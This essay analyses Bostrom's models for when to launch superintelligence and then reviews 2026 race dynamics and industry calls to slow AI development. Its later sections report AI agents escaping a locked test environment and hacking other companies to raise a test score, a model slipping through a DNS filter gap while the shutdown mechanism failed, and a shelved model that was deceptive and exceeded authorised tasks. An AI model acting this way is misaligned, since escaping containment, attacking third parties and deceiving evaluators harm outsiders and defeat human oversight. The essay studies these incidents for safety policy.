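As in Jones's model of AI and growth, a choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom adds it in his next model. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and p₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research cuts that risk by a fraction g each year. As a continuous rate this is r = −ln(1 − g), so after t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt). If the launch happens at time t, people can expect to live for

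**(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁**

more years. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary life they get while waiting. The rest is their chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best moment, compare launching now, at a risk of p, with waiting slightly longer:

1. People who die during the wait lose a 1 − p chance of a long life. Per year of delay, this costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years of life.
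2. Safety research lowers the risk for everyone else, which gains rp/m₁ years.
3. Each year of waiting is also a year of ordinary life, which gains 1.

Setting the loss equal to the gains gives

**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).**

People should wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. Solving p₀e^(−rt) = p for t gives the length of the wait:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].**

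If this comes out negative, the risk is already low enough to launch.

Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to the threshold. About a fifth of the people now alive die in that time, but waiting still raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 8 months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch immediately, because another year of research would lower it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of them would die.

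The formula gives these waits for other rates of progress:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
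| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, apparently by mistake. The longest waits occur when progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and pointless if it is very slow.

This model is not a general argument against a pause, although many readers took the paper as a plea for haste. Bostrom tabulates 49 combinations of risk and progress. Waiting is best in 29 of them, launching at once in 19, and never launching in one. These counts aren't probabilities, because he chose the combinations to cover a wide range. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström complains that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk, but in this model that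 happens only if safety research achieves nothing.

The figure of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, but raising it to a million would hardly change the result. One commenter thought it would make immediate launch the best choice almost everywhere, but as m₁ shrinks to zero, the threshold for 10% progress rises only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A larger prize increases the loss from dying in the launch as well as the loss from dying before it, so once the utopia is very good, making it better hardly strengthens the case for hurrying. The size of the prize matters more when it is modest. If success added only 20 years of life, people should wait until the risk fell to 6%, which would take 19.5 years from a 50% risk.

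### Too many deaths in the next decade

The 2.5% death rate is harder to defend. Among 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. Forty years is a reasonable average for the time people have left, but most people alive today will die several decades from now, when they are old. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next ten years and so exaggerates the loss of life from a short wait.

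If 1% of the people now living die each year, which is closer to the truth for the next decade or so, the threshold for 10% progress drops from 19% to 8%. The best wait lengthens from 9.4 years to about 17 starting from a 50% risk, and from 8 months to more than eight years starting from a 20% risk. This correction keeps the person-affecting view and the 1,400-year figure, but it changes the advice more than most of the paper's refinements do.

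### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications. He discounts later years by 3% a year, then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life today, and finally that people dislike risk. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
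| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| With a better life afterwards | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| With dislike of risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of a longer life more than that of a shorter one. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 are worth 18. The now-or-never limit therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

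A better life after the launch shortens the optimal wait, but only up to a point. With the same discounting and 10% progress, the threshold never rises above 34%, however good the utopia would be. Someone facing a 50% risk should still wait more than three years, even for a utopia of infinite value. When life after the launch would be much better, discounting also favours an earlier launch instead of a later one, because waiting postpones that better life.

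Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses a standard formula in which the value of a lifespan rises more slowly than its length, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from studies of health decisions. Someone with these preferences would take the gamble if the chance of doubling their lifespan were at least 60%, which seems rather bold. Under the same formula, without discounting, a person who insisted on a 90% chance would value 1,400 years only 1.7 times as much as 40, and would refuse any launch with a risk above 42%.

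The launch is still dangerous. In the version with all three complications, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 21% at the recommended time. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch with a 48% chance of killing everyone.

### The old and the young

An average also hides a serious conflict of interest between old and young people. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as that risk is below 48%. If it is 50% today, they should wait about four months. A 30-year-old in a rich country, who has only about a 0.1% chance of dying this year, should wait some 24 years, until the risk from AI is around 4% and ageing has raised their own yearly risk of dying to about 0.5%.

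People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives priority to the worse off should therefore favour an earlier date than the one that is best on average. He thinks the shorter lives of people in poor countries outweigh the effect of their younger populations, which might otherwise give them more time to wait.

Bostrom doesn't think the young deserve priority merely because they have lived fewer years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old's age gives them a stronger claim to it. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy, so that further years add little. This would favour much longer waits, since the old would gain little from a launch and the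 young could lose the decades they were counting on. He suspects the view owes its appeal to the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. In a survey of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

These differences could affect who pushes for speed and who pushes for delay. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short online commentary, notes that elderly politicians hold much of the power in the West and would have an extra incentive to rush. Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which the people who control the launch are always healthy and middle-aged. Each new group would prefer to wait a few more decades, so the launch might never happen.

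### Fast to the harbour, slowly to the berth

Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly once researchers have built a superintelligence that is ready to launch, and then to yield diminishing returns. Researchers today have to guess what such a system will be like, but once they have one, they can test it, probe how it fails and use it to help with their work.

In one of his scenarios, the system is ready today. Research cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A 20% risk falls to 14% after 0.3 years and to 10.5% after 1.3 years, but another five years would bring it only to 8%. The best pause in this case is 1.3 years. Across his eight scenarios, the recommended pauses range from nothing to a little over six years.

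If people could also choose how soon the system is ready, many of the scenarios favour building it as soon as possible. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away, research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, and launching without that research would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is to have the system ready immediately, then wait 1.3 years before launching it.

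In this example, the hurried launch has a 26% chance of killing everyone, while keeping the ten years and then pausing for another ten would reduce that to 16%. At Bostrom's death rate, the extra danger looks worthwhile, because 72% of the people now alive would reach the new era by hurrying and only 64% by going slowly. At a death rate of 1% a year, the figures are 73% and 75%, so hurrying saves no lives, and the remaining reasons for it are impatience and the better life afterwards.

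The plan also depends on someone being able to pause development. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably see a rival launch first. A pause by governments could last longer, but he lists many ways it might backfire. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

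His last model adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that their system has a 5% or an 80% chance of killing everyone, which averages 42.5%. If it passes one test, they should become 83% confident that it is the safer kind, and the average falls to 18%. If it fails, the average rises to 76%. It is then better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance, and testing can make the launch earlier or later.

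All this assumes that the system can't cheat. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that current safety tests are close to circular, because researchers can trust the results only if the AI is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, the researchers would learn nothing from a pass and would still face an average risk of 42.5%.

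### A generation that counts only itself

The paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis from the impersonal view, but he postponed it and says he might never complete it. Several commenters thought this omission decided the answer in advance. One compared the paper's stance to that of a person who will do anything to avoid dying and doesn't care who else suffers. That comparison is unfair, because the paper's calculation gives equal weight to everyone alive today.

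But if ten generations in a row had each accepted a 19% risk of extinction to improve their own lives, humanity would have had about a 12% chance of surviving all ten. Every generation after the first would have had reason to object to its ancestors' choice, and a person-affecting calculation leaves out those objections.

Bostrom replied in the comments that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out the parts separately is useful. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. A critic responded that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to a plague that left everyone healthy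 but sterile.

Evidence about ordinary people's views is mixed. In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of the American participants thought the step from 80% to everyone was a greater loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. When the researchers told participants that survivors would build a much better, long-lasting world, about three quarters thought so. People who expect a utopia may therefore care more than most about whether anyone survives to enjoy it.

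Even a little concern for later generations changes the timing. One commenter asked what would happen if living people were willing to give up 10% of their expected lifespan for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. The same online commentary lists outcomes worse than extinction among the biggest omissions, and other readers feared that a few people might use an obedient superintelligence to enslave the rest. In the basic model, the best wait would grow by about 11 months if one failure in ten were as bad as success is good and lasted as long, and by six and a half years if every failure were that bad.

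### The same score for a massacre

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk p can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out what this implies for a machine that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40, so in the now-or-never model people should switch it on. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet the machine gets the same score as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and someone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the launch is worse, because the machine leaves 240 million people alive.

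Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy improves at risks up to that level, and he built the later models because the simple one ignores fairness and people's dislike of risk. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Some people also care about unequal results, not just unequal chances, and the massacre leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing.

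His distinction between killing and allowing is hard to apply here, since launching a superintelligence is an act, and whoever does it knows the risk. The point about inequality is better, because in the gamble nobody gains from another person's death. But as the commenter noted, the objection also applies, with smaller numbers, to the later models. In several of them, the recommended launch has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and a plan that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries would also be an atrocity.

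### Nobody has asked the patients

A surgeon needs the patient's permission. Häggström describes a taxi driver who arrives at a bridge as it begins to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. The driver at least asks, whereas the heads of AI companies are taking a risk with eight billion people and have asked almost none of them for permission.

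The benefits of superintelligence are much larger than five minutes, so some risk may be worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström won't name his own, but warns against applying such a limit separately to every new system. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

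Informed consent in the medical sense is impossible for a decision like this. Nobody could carry out a large project if any one person could veto it. Letting a majority overrule the rest would mean that some people bear a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable requirement, and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

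Polls show little sign of such a majority. In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 72% of Americans wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and neither asked people to weigh the risk against a chance of living for centuries. But the wording can't easily explain such wide margins. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were far more evenly divided over speed.

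Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a lifespan of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they don't understand their own interests. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of people, and those with a terminal illness might answer very differently from the healthy.

Replying to a similar criticism in the comments, Bostrom wrote that a patient has the final say over an operation, but someone can still analyse the options to help the patient choose. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle anyone to act on the result.

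Another commenter predicted that people would remember the surgery and the harbour and forget the assumptions. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) seems to support this prediction. In it, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom conceded that readers might misuse the paper this way and said that he was no good at staying on message.

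### Now, later or by another route

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think it would be a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want to take the time to do it properly. They expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the sick and dying people its supporters hope to save. They argue that these people would have better odds with ordinary medical research, narrow AI that helps find treatments, and methods of preserving the brain after death until medicine can revive the person.

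This objection counts against the 97% limit more than against the timing models, which already allow for waiting. In Bostrom's basic model, the optimal delay is nearly 16 years if the initial risk is 99% and safety improves by 10% a year. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, namely how dangerous a launch would be and how fast research could make it safer.

The other routes reduce how much people lose by waiting. If ordinary medicine could give survivors the same 1,400 years three decades from now, people who never launched superintelligence could expect about 680 years on average, and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 51%. If such a breakthrough had only a 20% chance, the limit would still be 88%.

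Bostrom accepts that better medicine could justify a much longer delay. In his example, a treatment due within five years that slowed age-related decline by 90% would let people wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today. He works through eight schedules for safety research but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. A commenter reasonably asked why the paper examines only one of these factors in such detail when both determine the answer.

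Bostrom replied that research on ageing has progressed slowly, and that civilisation might collapse or go badly off course during a long wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing brain preservation methods work, but hardly anyone signs up for them. He added that AI might speed up medicine before it becomes superintelligent, which he took as another reason to pause late. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson, and want researchers to use narrow AI for medicine while staying as far as possible from anything that leads to superintelligence. Which of them is right depends on how much medicine can achieve with AI too weak to be dangerous.

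## 2026: Whether haste lowers the odds, and the calls to slow AI development

In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that somebody chooses when to launch superintelligence, and that the danger keeps falling until then. But rival developers may skip precautions for fear that another will finish first. If they do, hurrying makes the launch more dangerous.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem:

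1. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down.
3. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster, however careful the losing teams were.
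4. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

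**s = μ / (en),**

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 1, choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose both start at complete safety, where each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, but that subtracts only 0.005. So the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Winning becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more dangerous, and at a safety level of 1/2 the gain from another cut no longer exceeds the loss. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it was at complete safety.

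Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. With five teams, cutting safety by one point still raises a team's chance of winning by about one point. But each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, and safety falls to 20%. Less hostility between teams makes the race safer. If two teams each value the other's success half as much as their own, neither gains by cutting safety at all.

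The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The paper's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to catch up. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 60% safety. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 30%, for a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth half of 60%, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose any more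 safety, the second team would do better by trying to overtake. A leader with a smaller lead therefore chooses less safety, which makes close races the most dangerous.

The risk is lower if skill matters more than cutting corners. Doubling μ to 2 changes the first row of the table to 0%, 33% and 42%. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because one of them will probably be good enough to win without taking risks.

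Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are illustrative. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that precautions can also attract staff and customers, which leads other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He calls this competition over safety a "race to the top" and says it works best for a company in the lead, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then drawing its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, which is not worthwhile if the safety standards at the top are still far too low.

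### Less time to test and to decide

Speed can be dangerous even without rivals, because some checks take a fixed amount of time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models when the report came out.

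A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, if a safety study takes three months, then by the time it appears, the newest models can handle tasks almost 1.8 times as long as the models it tested. If a legislature spends a year on a law, the newest models at the end will have ten times the time horizon of those available when it began. A longer time horizon doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous, and the same models can help with safety research. But if people need to watch a model in use for several months before they trust it, models with longer time horizons will be available by the time they do.

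Part of the acceleration comes from AI itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which each generation of AI helps build the next. If this continued without human involvement, there could be almost no time to check each generation.

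### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

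A week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that AI could create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". They also write that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people need them, but they don't call for a pause. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The two teams in the race model have the same problem, since both would prefer complete safety for everyone, but either would put itself at a disadvantage by choosing it alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal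 comment on the letter that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The US government had already held back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such restrictions control who may use a finished model, which is different from limiting how fast a company develops the next one.

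### OpenAI's two pauses

Some companies did slow down on their own for a while. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI promised to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and do more alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

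On 20 September another model escaped its restricted training environment. The research model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The shutdown mechanism then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

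OpenAI described the resulting changes in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

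OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a project's risks are acceptable, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Aviation and nuclear power companies write such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

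In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

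### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei had done as much as anyone to describe what fast progress could bring. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which begins with how delay harms people. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

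He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which worried him because a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

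He thinks a pause in 2023, when some people first called for one, would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant faults. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that the public needs time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

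Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and they would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

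Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Its most original provision limits the speed of self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people some time to study each generation of models before using it to build the next.

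Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" between companies that are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improve.

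Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait for each model generation hardly deserved comment. He had earlier compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. If six more generations separate today's models from dangerous ones, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days.

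Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, tried to estimate how much time each measure would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
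| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities come 2 to 3 days later |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and he gives wide uncertainty ranges for the waiting periods. Still, a delay to one step of development can delay the final result by much less. Amodei may be right that six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

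### What the extra time has bought

Companies used the delays of 2026 to make repairs. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI disconnected its frontier training from the internet and built a faster way to stop the training. But the number of repairs doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe has fallen, and Anthropic's total counts a trivial flaw the same as one that could have let somebody steal a model.

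Some of the benefit came from moving staff to safety work rather than from waiting. Constantin reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 others. A company could do that without delaying anything. But the two measures help each other, because a delay gives the new safety staff something to work on before the next model exists, and moving researchers off capabilities delays the next model.

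OpenAI's experience is harder to interpret. In August, it set out to secure its research environments, among other tasks, but a month later a model escaped from one of them. Either two weeks was too little time or OpenAI spent it on the wrong faults. From the second escape, the company also learned that its shutdown mechanism didn't work, which it might not have discovered by waiting. Such trial and error works only while the systems that escape are too weak to do irreparable harm, and Amodei expects that to change soon.

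The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that testing can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that extra time made the next model safe. OpenAI may have removed the cause of the deception or produced a model that hides it better.

However, the delays only had to reduce risk slightly to be worthwhile. Even if only people alive now count, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that everyone dies is worth roughly a year's delay, so a six-week delay would have to cut that risk by only about a tenth of a point. If the benefits of AI are delayed by only two or three days, as dangerous capabilities are in Lifland's model, the necessary cut is 14 to 21 times smaller.

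### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was seeking rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable. Limiting how fast every company can develop AI tends to keep the current leaders ahead, and large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public and had investors to please.

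According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. A company writing a law to benefit itself would probably ask for the opposite. Even a self-serving rule can make everyone safer. Lawmakers could deal with much of the problem by applying the rules only to developers of the most powerful models and by choosing evaluators whom the companies don't pay.

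The fear of falling behind China is a more serious objection. Axios reports that US companies and officials think a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead, and that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are closing the gap. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would extend the American lead and leave more time to work on safety.

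A pause can also fail on its own terms. Bostrom lists several ways, most of which would make a badly designed pause worse than none:

- People may pause too early, while the available systems are still too primitive to teach researchers much, and then be unwilling to pause again when it would help. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a version of this argument.
- Development may move to countries or companies that take fewer precautions.
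- Armed forces may take it over. A government that bans private work on superintelligence might continue the work in secret, where few outsiders could check its safety.
- The pause may become permanent, a form of lock-in, because officials or voters never agree that the danger has passed. Everyone now alive would then die without the medicine they were waiting for.
- Progress may jump when the pause ends. If the available computing power doubles every year and a ban on larger training runs lasts three years, the first run afterwards could be eight times as large. Developers would skip the intermediate systems that might have shown them what was going wrong.

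These dangers depend heavily on the type of pause. A two-week wait inside one company is unlikely to lead to military involvement or become permanent, but it lets rivals catch up. A worldwide ban on large training runs would prevent that, but would carry most of the danger of becoming permanent or ending in a jump in capabilities. Rules that let training runs grow slowly would leave less of a backlog. A pause may come too early, but waiting for the ideal moment is also risky because, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, people may recognise that moment only after it has passed.

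### One company, one country or many

A company that slows down alone can start immediately and knows its own systems better than any regulator does. But it can wait only as long as its lead allows. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 days for Anthropic, as one would expect from the race model. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

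Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going beyond each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not yet said where the first limit would be or what would count as showing that safeguards work. Amodei warns that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without the government's help.

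A national law would bind all the companies in one country. If five American teams and one Chinese team are racing, with e = 1, μ = 1 and no team aware of any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 83%. If a law made the five American teams act as one, the chance would fall to 50%.

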